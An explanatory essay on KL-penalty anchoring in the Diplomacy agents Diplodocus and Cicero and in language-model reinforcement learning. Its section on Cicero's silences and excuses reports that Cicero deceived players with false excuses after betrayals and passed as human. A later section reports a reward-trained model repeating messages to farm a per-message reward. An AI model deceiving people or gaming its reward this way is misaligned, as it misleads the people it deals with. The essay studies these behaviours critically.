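Here u(a) is the expected score and τ(a) is the human probability of the action, given the conversation. The weight is 30 times the one that Diplodocus used for most of its orders. It also discourages breaking promises. If people in Cicero's position keep their word 99 times for every time they break it, Cicero must gain at least 0.003 · ln 99, or 1.4 percentage points of the final score, by breaking its word.

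Cicero was less able than Diplodocus to choose orders that people would find strange. Its search started with 60 proposals, half from the anchor and half from the policy trained by self-play, but kept only the 35 with the highest probability under the anchor.

In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and has proposed that England stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own forces. If England refuses, it predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees only on condition that French armies leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies in place, because leaving would expose it too much.

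### Messages written from planned orders

Cicero's dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained first on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games. If it only imitated those messages, it would write what a person might write in the same position, even if that did not fit Cicero's plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave it an extra input, called an intent, which lists planned orders for the sender and the recipient.

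Because human messages are not labeled with intents, the researchers trained another model to infer them from each conversation, after removing the 5% of turns on which the player had most likely lied. In a small test, the inferred orders matched the content of the message 97% of the time. The dialogue model then learned to write each human message from its inferred intent.

During a game, the intent contains the orders that Cicero currently plans to give. It also contains orders for the recipient. Cicero picks the ones that are best for itself from those that the recipient might accept and that people would plausibly discuss. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

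Two expert players on the research team rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them.

| Information given to the dialogue model | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and position | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, position and intent (Cicero) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

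Even the full model contradicted the position in about one in eight messages, so Cicero filtered its messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers were trained to tell human messages from flawed ones, such as copies with the wrong province name. Together they rejected 53% of the messages in Cicero's tournament games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely.

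An honest message can also ruin Cicero's plan, for example by telling the player who holds Holland that Cicero will attack it. A third filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's orders and how that would affect Cicero's score. When eight candidate messages differed enough in estimated value, Cicero dropped the worst three and chose at random from the rest. Experts preferred the messages it kept to those it dropped 62% of the time, a modest improvement over chance.

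### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 games in a league on webDiplomacy between August 19 and October 13, 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

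Cicero scored more than double its opponents' average, but this comparison slightly overstates its advantage because every point Cicero gained also lowered that average. Its score was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. The two versions of Diplodocus had averaged 26% and 27% in games without messages, though against different people and with different rules for ending the game.

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing with an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and they expected players to treat it differently if they knew. They told the players afterwards. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, although one player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game. The researchers think the short turns helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

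A high score alone does not show how much the conversation contributed. Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with those it had planned before any messages that turn. After talking, Cicero coordinated its supports with other players more effectively, though pairs of people still coordinated better.

### Tactics and persuasion

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's tactical skill from its communication skill. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero held all seven seats. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Those three sent ordinary messages in 60 games, only messages about game actions in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the rest.

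Meaningful messages made little difference. In the best condition, messages about game actions gained Cicero 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. But copies of Cicero share their networks and already predict similar orders from one another, so they probably have less need to communicate than strangers do.

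Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero took the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 games, or 83%. Cicero held 59% of the seats, so its copies would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. They would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time, so this is still strong evidence that Cicero was the better player. Its advantage varied by power. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centers and people with 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

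To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation and recorded Cicero's plans at the same point. They counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the order but gave it in the end. They also counted broken commitments, in which a player agreed to give an order and then did not.

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
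|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People followed another person's suggestions about twice as often as Cicero's. One likely reason is that Cicero evaluates a message only by its effect on the current turn and not, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, by its effect on a relationship over the rest of the game.

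But the players in this study knew that some opponents were computers, and became better at identifying them as a game went on, so they may have ignored good suggestions because a computer sent them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, even though Cicero appeared to break fewer commitments. They also marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero and 45 to people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages people sent. The lies make up about 5.3% of the messages people sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to each other, which is a smaller relative difference.

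The figures for broken commitments are the least reliable of these. A program extracted the promised orders from the messages. In a checked sample, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also could not detect false promises of a general alliance.

### Cicero's silences and excuses

Meta presents honesty as one of Cicero's strengths as a player, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) accuse Cicero of deception in their survey *AI Deception*. Cicero's low rate of broken commitments supports Meta's description, but that rate covers only promises about specific orders.

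Cicero's design has a similar limit. An intent links a message to orders for the current turn and the next few, but not to what Cicero says about its reasons or earlier turns. Cicero can also send a truthful message, then change its plan a minute later without correcting the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as deception even if the sender meant what they wrote, because the recipient still acts on a false belief.

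Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, reports in Dharna and colleagues' collection that the agent often stopped answering a player's messages when it had decided to betray them or do something that would annoy them. On the next turn, it would write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time" and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often forgave it and kept working with it, as long as it didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly.

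The excuse was false, since Cicero replanned after every message it received. Zijlstra suspects it came from the training data, where people often write this after a silence. An imitation model can learn when people use such a line without learning that it should be true.

Zijlstra says Cicero fell silent because the filter for strategic harm rejected every honest message. The paper's supplement describes a filter that dropped only three of eight candidate messages, so it could not have silenced Cicero alone. Other filters could have rejected the remaining five. The rules for starting conversations may also have contributed. After the first two game years, they made Cicero write to a player if it planned to cooperate with them or attack the same opponent, but no rule made it write before a betrayal.

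Cicero may therefore have stayed silent without deciding to hide its plans, although the filter for strategic harm did favor messages that concealed damaging information. Meta's description fits Cicero's statements about its next orders fairly well, but not its excuses.

### Negotiation tactics of people and language models

Newer work uses general-purpose language models, which can already write English before they are given a game of Diplomacy but may still negotiate differently from people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared humans and language models on eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and sharing information about other players. They checked several models against expert labels for 128 messages, then had a language model label the messages in 4,000 human games.

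All eight tactics were more common among players who gained supply centers that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. Part of this may reflect how much players talked. After adjusting for message length, Li and colleagues found that discussing moves and building rapport still had the largest positive associations, while reassurance and sharing information had negative ones. These results do not show that the tactics caused the gains, because a player in a good position may have more moves to discuss and more people eager to talk.

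Three small open models took over one side of a conversation in 1,000 negotiation phases from human games. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to human tactics. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was the furthest from them. All three had trouble matching how people share personal thoughts and reassure one another. Their messages also sounded more certain than those of people, who hedged, joked and changed their minds.

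Li and colleagues then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which players had gained centers. This brought all three closer to the human mix of tactics, though Magistral, which had started closest, improved only slightly. Cicero's language training also began with human messages. The study did not test whether the models played better afterwards or whether people preferred to negotiate with them.

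### Training a language model on the score

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined a language model whose reward directly affected how it wrote. The model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, trained on full-press Diplomacy for 25 reinforcement learning steps, with no KL penalty for departing from the original model. It earned 1 point for each supply center it gained and lost 1 for each it lost, with a small bonus for holding more centers than at the start. It also earned 0.02 points for each message sent during movement phases, so 50 messages earned as much as capturing a center.

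To find changes in the transcripts, the researchers ran them through a separate model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They then looked for features that became more or less active as training progressed. In the run where Qwen's score improved, the features suggested that Qwen increasingly played an emperor, with royal titles and references to Napoleon. They also suggested that garbled text and messages in French, Italian and other languages became more common.

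Yan and colleagues tested these findings with three language models and, in a separate study, with people. They showed them pairs of short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. They then repeated the question with a hint, such as that foreign languages become more common. The table shows how many percentage points the hint added to accuracy.

| Hint about later training | Language-model judges | People |
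|---|---|---|
| More imperial role-play | +47 | +35 |
| More division of the map into "my area" and "your area" | +42 | +52 |
| More use of foreign languages | +34 | −28 |

The evidence for imperial role-play is fairly consistent, but the evidence for foreign languages is weak. With the hint, people chose correctly only 20% of the time, partly because several of the pairs they saw contained no foreign language. The human study was also small, with 277 responses across 18 hints.

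The result for the language-model judges is less convincing than it looks because of how Yan and colleagues chose the excerpts. If a behavior was supposed to increase during training, they took the late excerpt from places where the feature was active and the early one at random. A judge told to look for foreign languages could then succeed even if they were equally common throughout training. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average benefit across hints was similar, but they do not report that result separately for foreign languages or say what share of the messages was in a foreign language.

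If the change was real, it was different from inventing a private code, because people can read French and Italian. A model playing an emperor might also use French for effect. The garbled text would be a more serious loss of readability, but the hint about it lowered people's accuracy by 19 points.

The evidence that the model began to repeat itself is better. It sent more duplicate messages as training went on, as expected when every message earns a reward. It also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, although diary entries earned no reward. Keyword searches of the transcripts confirmed both changes.

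It is less clear whether the agent became more deceptive. A language model that summarized the transcripts produced the hypothesis that the agent increasingly offered peace just before attacking. Giving this hypothesis to language-model judges as a hint did not significantly help them, and giving it to people lowered their accuracy by 23 points. But the excerpts were only 250 tokens long, and a betrayal may be impossible to recognize without the moves that follow.

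Some of the learned tactics may be useful. Yan and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model a prompt describing ten behaviors from the successful run, such as building coalitions and issuing ultimatums. Its average score as France rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The paper describes ten games with the prompt and ten without, but its reported p-value of 0.006 matches twenty of each. With ten of each, the p-value would be about 0.05. The prompt did not mention foreign languages or the imperial persona, so the experiment does not show whether either one helped.

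Only one of the two runs improved; the other stalled because the model did not learn to use the command that ends a phase. Yan and colleagues did not train a version with a KL penalty, so their results cannot show whether the penalty would have prevented the changes in language, or how much it would have reduced the improvement in play.

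## The same penalty in language-model training

Many developers include a KL penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning. Its formula is almost the same as in the Diplomacy agents, but it restrains the model that is learning, whereas Diplodocus used strong penalties mostly to predict other players. Yan and colleagues, however, trained their Diplomacy-playing language model without a KL penalty.

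### A game with one player

A language model writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. For reinforcement learning, one can treat the model as a policy, the prompt x as the position and the entire reply y as one action. A reward function r(x, y) scores the reply, usually as an estimate of how much people would like it. In the form given by *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the objective for one prompt is

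Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref),

and training maximizes its average over many prompts. The sum runs over all possible replies, and β is the weight of the penalty. The reference model, π_ref, is a fixed language model. It is usually the model from which this training starts, which developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good replies.

The policy that maximizes the objective is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

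where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all replies add up to 1. This is piKL's solution for fixed opponents, with the reference model as the anchor policy, the reward as the action's value and β as λ. The same proof works for both. In Diplomacy the formula was only a first step, because an action's value changes whenever the other six players change their policies. Here there are no other players, so a given reply always earns the same reward and there is exactly one best policy.

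Calculating that policy is harder than in Diplomacy, where the search compares a few dozen candidate actions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue a passage by 24 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations. That is too many to sum over to compute Z, so training has to approach the optimal policy gradually. To measure how close it came, the researchers approximated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, a small model fell well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

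The values of β and λ are not directly comparable, because rewards come on different scales. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the reference model's replies, and they used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. If one summary's reward is a standard deviation higher than another's, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty is more restrictive than this factor suggests, because the factor applies to a whole summary, which could be 75 tokens long. Spread evenly over that length, the change is a factor of only 1.14 per token.

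### Counting the penalty token by token

Training estimates the divergence from replies that the model itself writes. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models is a sum:

ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ ln( π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ).

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and both models condition on the prompt and all earlier tokens. Suppose the model in training gives the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.625. The logarithms of the ratios are 1.10, 0 and −0.22, which add up to 0.88. With β at 0.1, training subtracts 0.088 from the reply's reward. The sum for a single reply can be negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus, but its average over the model's own replies is the KL divergence, which can't be negative.

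*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) explains the two halves of each term. The reference model's log-probability rewards tokens that are likely in realistic conversation. The other half, −ln π, rewards the model for varying its choices, which matters because dialogue models tend to end up repeating a few replies.

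If the reference model gives a reply zero probability, so does the solution, because no finite reward can make the product positive. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, but training can reinforce only replies that the model generates, and at first it generates what the reference model would. An extremely improbable reply may therefore never be generated or reinforced, like an order that never reaches Diplodocus's list of candidate actions.

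A reply can also look strange to a reader but receive only a small penalty. Suppose a model switches to French in the middle of an English negotiation, and the reference model gives the first French word a probability of one in a thousand. If the model always makes this switch, it adds at least 6.9 to the divergence. The reference model then gives further French a higher probability, so the remaining words add little. A private code with no pattern the reference model could predict would add to the penalty at nearly every token. The penalty should therefore discourage an invented code far more than the French and Italian that seemed to spread during Yan and colleagues' training.

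### Negotiation bots, melodies and human preferences

Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, encountered language drift five years before Cicero. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which two players chat about how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each player values the items differently, and neither scores anything if they fail to agree. The researchers first trained agents to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to train them to score more points. When both agents in a conversation kept learning, their messages diverged from human language.

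Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one of the two agents so that it kept imitating people. The other agent learned by negotiating with it, and received one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The table shows each agent's average score out of 10, followed by its partner's.

| Agent | With the imitation agent | With people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
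|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, with planning during the chat | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

The measures kept the language close to human. On human messages, the learning agent's perplexity was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for imitation. A perplexity of 5.86 means that the agent predicted each word about as well as if it were choosing among 5.86 equally likely words. Lewis and colleagues note that part of the difference may come from the agent choosing to say different things, rather than from worse English.

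The scores carried over less well. Reinforcement learning gained 1.7 points with the imitation agent but lost 0.4 with people, because more negotiations failed. When there was a deal, the agent averaged 6.4 with people, slightly more than the 6.2 of plain imitation. The imitation agents were too willing to compromise, so an agent that learned from them could be stubborn and still reach a deal. In Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues later tried to correct this weakness of best responses to imitation.

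Mixing in human dialogues also differs from a KL penalty. The dialogues train the model on what people wrote to each other, while a KL penalty compares the model with the reference in whatever conversations the model produces, including ones that people would never have had.

KL penalties for sequence models had appeared a few months before the negotiation bots, in work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a melody and kept a fixed copy. They then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory and penalized it for departing from the copy. Many earlier researchers had used imitation only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote what the network had learned, much as HumanDNVI drifted from human play. Jaques and colleagues wanted to keep that knowledge because hand-written rules cannot capture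 everything that makes a melody good. They added the rules because networks trained only on data produced melodies that wandered.

In their 2019 work on chatbots, Jaques and colleagues based the reward on people's reactions, such as a positive tone or a longer conversation. The chatbot learned from a fixed collection of conversations with more than 40 earlier models and could not try new replies during training. Without such trials, reinforcement learning tends to overestimate the value of replies for which it has no data. The penalty steered the chatbot towards replies that were likely to be in the collection.

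Ziegler and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward learned from human judgments. Labelers chose the best of four continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained the language model on the reward model's scores. They give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the model from moving too far outside the range of text on which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the task's definition. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

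Runs with the same β sometimes ended at different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training. After each step, they raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. The target for happy continuations was 10, which over 24 tokens makes a typical token about 1.5 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. Although training used only 5,000 human comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness.

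The summaries showed a limit of the penalty. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences in 98% of cases for news articles and 71% for Reddit posts. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers in a hurry favored copying because it is quick to check. The penalty probably did little to prevent copying, since copied sentences are fluent and the reference model can easily predict the rest of a sentence once copying has begun.

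### Reward as evidence

Developers later used this recipe widely under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) say that the reason for the penalty was not widely understood. They interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence. The reference model is the prior, or the probabilities before the evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the result is the updated model.

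Suppose the reference model gives a polite reply 20% of the time and a rude reply 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the polite reply and 0 for the rude one. At β = 1, the update raises the probability of the polite reply to 40%. At β = 0.5 it reaches 65%, and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%, because a low β amounts to treating the reward as nearly conclusive evidence.

Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible reply. They consider plain reward maximization the wrong objective for a language model because it is supposed to produce a range of text. With the penalty, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the divergence from the updated model, which still has the variety of the original.

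The same view applies to hard rules. To stop a model from cursing, a developer can set the probability of every reply that contains a curse to zero and rescale the others, which keeps their relative probabilities the same. This requires no training, because the developer can discard replies that contain curses and sample again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the general proof for an agent's entire run rather than a single reply.

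Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain some observed regularities. In one large study, for example, the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model. The account also gives little guidance on choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but adds that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training at a chosen divergence.

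A Diplomacy player's policy is also a Bayesian update of human play if the other players' policies are fixed. But when all seven players adjust, the evidence for each player's orders depends on the updated policies of the other six. This is why the Munich example could have two opposite outcomes at a weight of 0.5, and the formula for one player does not determine which one occurs.

### What the penalty does in each case

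| | Diplodocus | Language model trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| **Anchor** | Imitation policy trained on human games | Usually the same model before reinforcement learning |
| **Source of the reward** | Final score, estimated by a value network | Reward model trained on human judgments |
| **What the penalty guards against** | Conventions that people do not share | Errors in the reward model, and loss of fluent and varied text |
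| **Whose behavior it shapes** | Mainly the predicted play of the other six players | The model's own replies |
| **Equilibrium** | Search approximates one among seven players | None, since there is a single best policy |
| **When it applies** | In training and in every search during a game | In training only |

The two anchors are more alike than the table suggests, because a language model also learns from people, by predicting human text. But the reference model need not match that text exactly. Ziegler and colleagues made theirs favor its likelier tokens more strongly, which improved its samples. The penalty then kept the trained model close to this adjusted version.

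The dangers in Diplomacy and language-model training also overlap. A language model that stops writing fluent English loses a convention it shares with its readers, and in Diplomacy the penalty may also have protected agents from errors in their value networks. But a Diplomacy agent with a perfectly accurate score can still fail because it expects support that nobody gives. A language model with a perfect reward function would not have this problem, because the reward would already account for people's reactions to its replies.

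The most important difference is whose behavior the penalty shapes. The strongest penalty Diplodocus used in forecasting the other players was a thousand times the one it used for most of its own orders. Bakhtin and colleagues reasoned that the best way to cooperate with people is closer to playing a best response to human play than to imitating it.

An ordinary language model in training has no such division. The same β that keeps its replies fluent also penalizes every unusual idea in them. A closer equivalent of Diplodocus would use one model, held near human text, to predict how people will respond, and a second, almost unpenalized model to decide what to write. That would be riskier than in Diplomacy, where the rules give every legal order a fixed meaning no matter how rarely people use it. The second model could produce text that nobody understands. Cicero avoided this problem because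 the part that wrote its messages was never trained with a reward.

Some game-playing agents do not differ from language models in this way. The earlier agents of Jacob and colleagues used one λ for all seven players, so a high value made both their own play and their forecasts more human. The driving agents in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* are closer still, because their penalty applies directly to the policy that drives the car. All the cars in self-play use that policy, so the penalty also makes each car's training partners more human. It therefore serves the same purpose as the Diplomacy penalty but works like the one in language-model training.

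The driving study measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so its penalty lacks the term that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. The study adds a separate bonus for this.

### Self-play between language models

Jacob and colleagues compare their Diplomacy method with work in robotics and with AlphaStar, but do not present it as related to language-model training. Korbak and colleagues trace the language-model penalty to a general theory that treats decision making as probabilistic inference. The two methods share a formula, but this does not show that a result in one field will hold in the other.

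In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, who worked on both Diplomacy papers and later joined OpenAI, describes a popular analogy between language models and the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then gained strength by searching during play, and its line of programs eventually far surpassed people through self-play. Language models have followed the first two steps by training on human text and then reasoning at length before they answer, so many people expect self-play to be next.

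Brown thinks this step will be harder than it was in Go, because Go is a two-player zero-sum game and most of what people want from language models is not. Developers could create a two-player zero-sum game by having one model pose mathematics problems and another solve them. But the first model could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard but uninteresting, and self-play would then improve the models at a game nobody cares about.

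Brown began work on Diplomacy by looking for an equilibrium strategy, as in poker, but concluded that an agent has to understand the other players and adapt to them. In his comparison, a newcomer to a table where everyone speaks French should not keep talking in English. He used to believe that an agent needs an explicit model of the other players, but he now expects sufficiently capable language models to develop one on their own. If he is right, a language model might not need the separate forecasts that Diplodocus made, though he offers this expectation as an opinion, not an experimental result.

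*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) sets up a game much like the one Brown warns about. To keep improving without new prompts from people, a single model alternates between a challenger, which writes prompts, and a solver, which answers them. Training penalizes the model's KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original model. This can keep the challenger from writing gibberish, but it may not prevent pointless requests in fluent English, such as multiplying two huge numbers. The model also gives itself a reward, which could favor worthwhile prompts if the model can recognize them.

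In another kind of self-play, two copies of a model answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better reply. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, and finding an equilibrium matters again. *RSPO* (2025) adds a penalty for diverging from the reference model to existing methods of this type without changing their loss functions. It tries KL divergence in both directions and chi-square divergence. It can estimate D(π_ref ‖ π) by drawing new replies from the reference model, because that divergence is an average over the reference model's replies. Bakhtin and colleagues' theorem that the penalized game has only one equilibrium is more relevant here than in seven-player Diplomacy. The two copies do not have to cooperate, so the conventions that separated DORA's two runs are not an obstacle.

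The strongest evidence against general pessimism about self-play comes from the game that Lewis and colleagues invented. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports that language models trained with copies of themselves scored 14 to 17 times higher than the original models in self-play, and 2.5 to 6 times higher with people. The researchers varied the game's goal from fully cooperative to strictly competitive. The models improved with people in both cooperation and competition, even though no theory guarantees this outside competitive games.

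These ratios are large partly because the models started out so poor. A score can rise fourteenfold only if it starts at or below about 7% of the maximum, so much of the gain may have come from learning to finish a negotiation at all. The smaller improvement with people suggests that some of what the models learned worked only with copies of themselves.

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* uses filtered behavior cloning, which does not need a KL penalty. The model plays many games with itself, learns to imitate the successful ones, and repeats this for several rounds. One round, much like Korbak and colleagues' example of discarding replies with curses, changes how often the model says things but selects only from what it already says. Over many rounds the model could still drift, since each round starts from the model the last one produced.

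Lewis and colleagues' agents drifted from ordinary English when both sides learned, but they had learned the language from only 5,808 short dialogues. A modern language model starts with a far better command of the language and of how people bargain. DORA started from random play, with no such knowledge. A model that already shares people's conventions may be able to learn a good deal from copies of itself before it loses those conventions.

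## What happens when language models train with a weaker penalty or none

Since 2025, many developers have taught language models to reason by rewarding correct answers that a program can check. The model writes out its working, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then gives an answer. In mathematics, the program compares this answer with a known one, and in programming, it runs the model's code on test cases. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a human partner, so the main reason for a human anchor in Diplomacy doesn't seem to apply. Several groups have dropped the KL penalty from this kind of training, and others have kept it at a very low weight.

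### Why developers dropped the penalty

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for dropping the penalty. When the reward comes from a model of human judgments, the penalty keeps the language model close to text on which the reward model is accurate. A program that checks answers is just as accurate when the working is strange, so the penalty isn't needed for this purpose. Such a program can still reward wrong answers, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem, but it usually has fewer weaknesses than a learned reward. Setting β to zero also saves the memory and computing power needed to run the reference model. The paper sets β to zero throughout, so it has no comparison of its own between training with and without the penalty.

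*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason. The developers considered the restriction unnecessary because a model moves far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. This argument is weaker because it shows that a penalty would hinder that learning, but not that the movement is harmless. The developers also made the answers easy to check by rewriting about 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c.

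The 32-billion-parameter model in *DAPO*, trained without the penalty, scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A DeepSeek model with the same starting point had scored 47% after twice as many training steps. But *DAPO* credits the improvement over its own baseline, from 30% to 50%, to five other changes and gives no separate figure for removing the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a later method for training on very long answers, also removed the penalty.

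Both groups modified GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward r with the others:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Correct answers then get a value A of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every token in a correct answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the divisions by the standard deviation and by the length of the answer.

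Even without a KL penalty, these methods limit how fast a model changes. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction since the model wrote the answers, a rule called clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. The fraction is usually 20%, but *DAPO* uses 28% for increases. With *DAPO*'s limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to about 0.0128 in one round. But the next round starts from the new probability, so the token could become almost certain within 19 rounds. A penalty with a fixed reference model, unlike clipping, limits the total change across rounds.

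### Moving the reference model

NVIDIA kept the penalty in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. NVIDIA started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, then trained it on about 136,000 problems with a penalty weight of β = 0.0001. As training continued, the penalty came to dominate the training loss, and the model improved less and less. The replacements allowed the model to keep learning.

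The formula for the best policy shows what such a reset does. With a fixed reference model, training can at most multiply each reply's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale. If the result becomes the new reference model, the next stage multiplies by the same factor again. After k stages,

πₖ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k · r(y)/β ),

which is what a single stage would produce with a weight of β/k. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 point, and β is 0.5. The first stage can raise its accuracy to 6.9%, and no amount of further training will take it higher. With one reset it can reach 36%, and with two, 80%. Real training rarely reaches the optimum at each stage, so the equivalence is approximate.

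Resetting the reference model also changes which behavior the penalty discourages. If the model has begun to mix languages, the new reference model mixes them too, and the penalty now discourages a return to English alone. In Diplomacy, the equivalent would be replacing the human imitation policy with the agent's own policy halfway through training. The agent could then drift away from human play in stages, even with a heavy penalty in each stage.

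It is surprising that a weight of 0.0001 could hold a model back at all, since the same weight hardly restrained Diplodocus. One possible explanation is the way NVIDIA estimates the divergence. For text sampled from the model, it calculates

ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref / π.

This estimate is never negative, and its average is the KL divergence, but single values can be very large. If the model writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gave 0.9, the estimate for that token is 892, whereas the plain logarithm of the ratio would be −6.8. A few such tokens could cause sudden jumps in the measured divergence. NVIDIA saw such jumps but did not test this explanation.

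NVIDIA's results do not show how much the resets helped. Each reset also restarted the optimizer, clearing its running averages from earlier updates, and NVIDIA often changed the data, the rewards or the number of answers per question at the same time. Over all of training, scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put the answer in the requested format.

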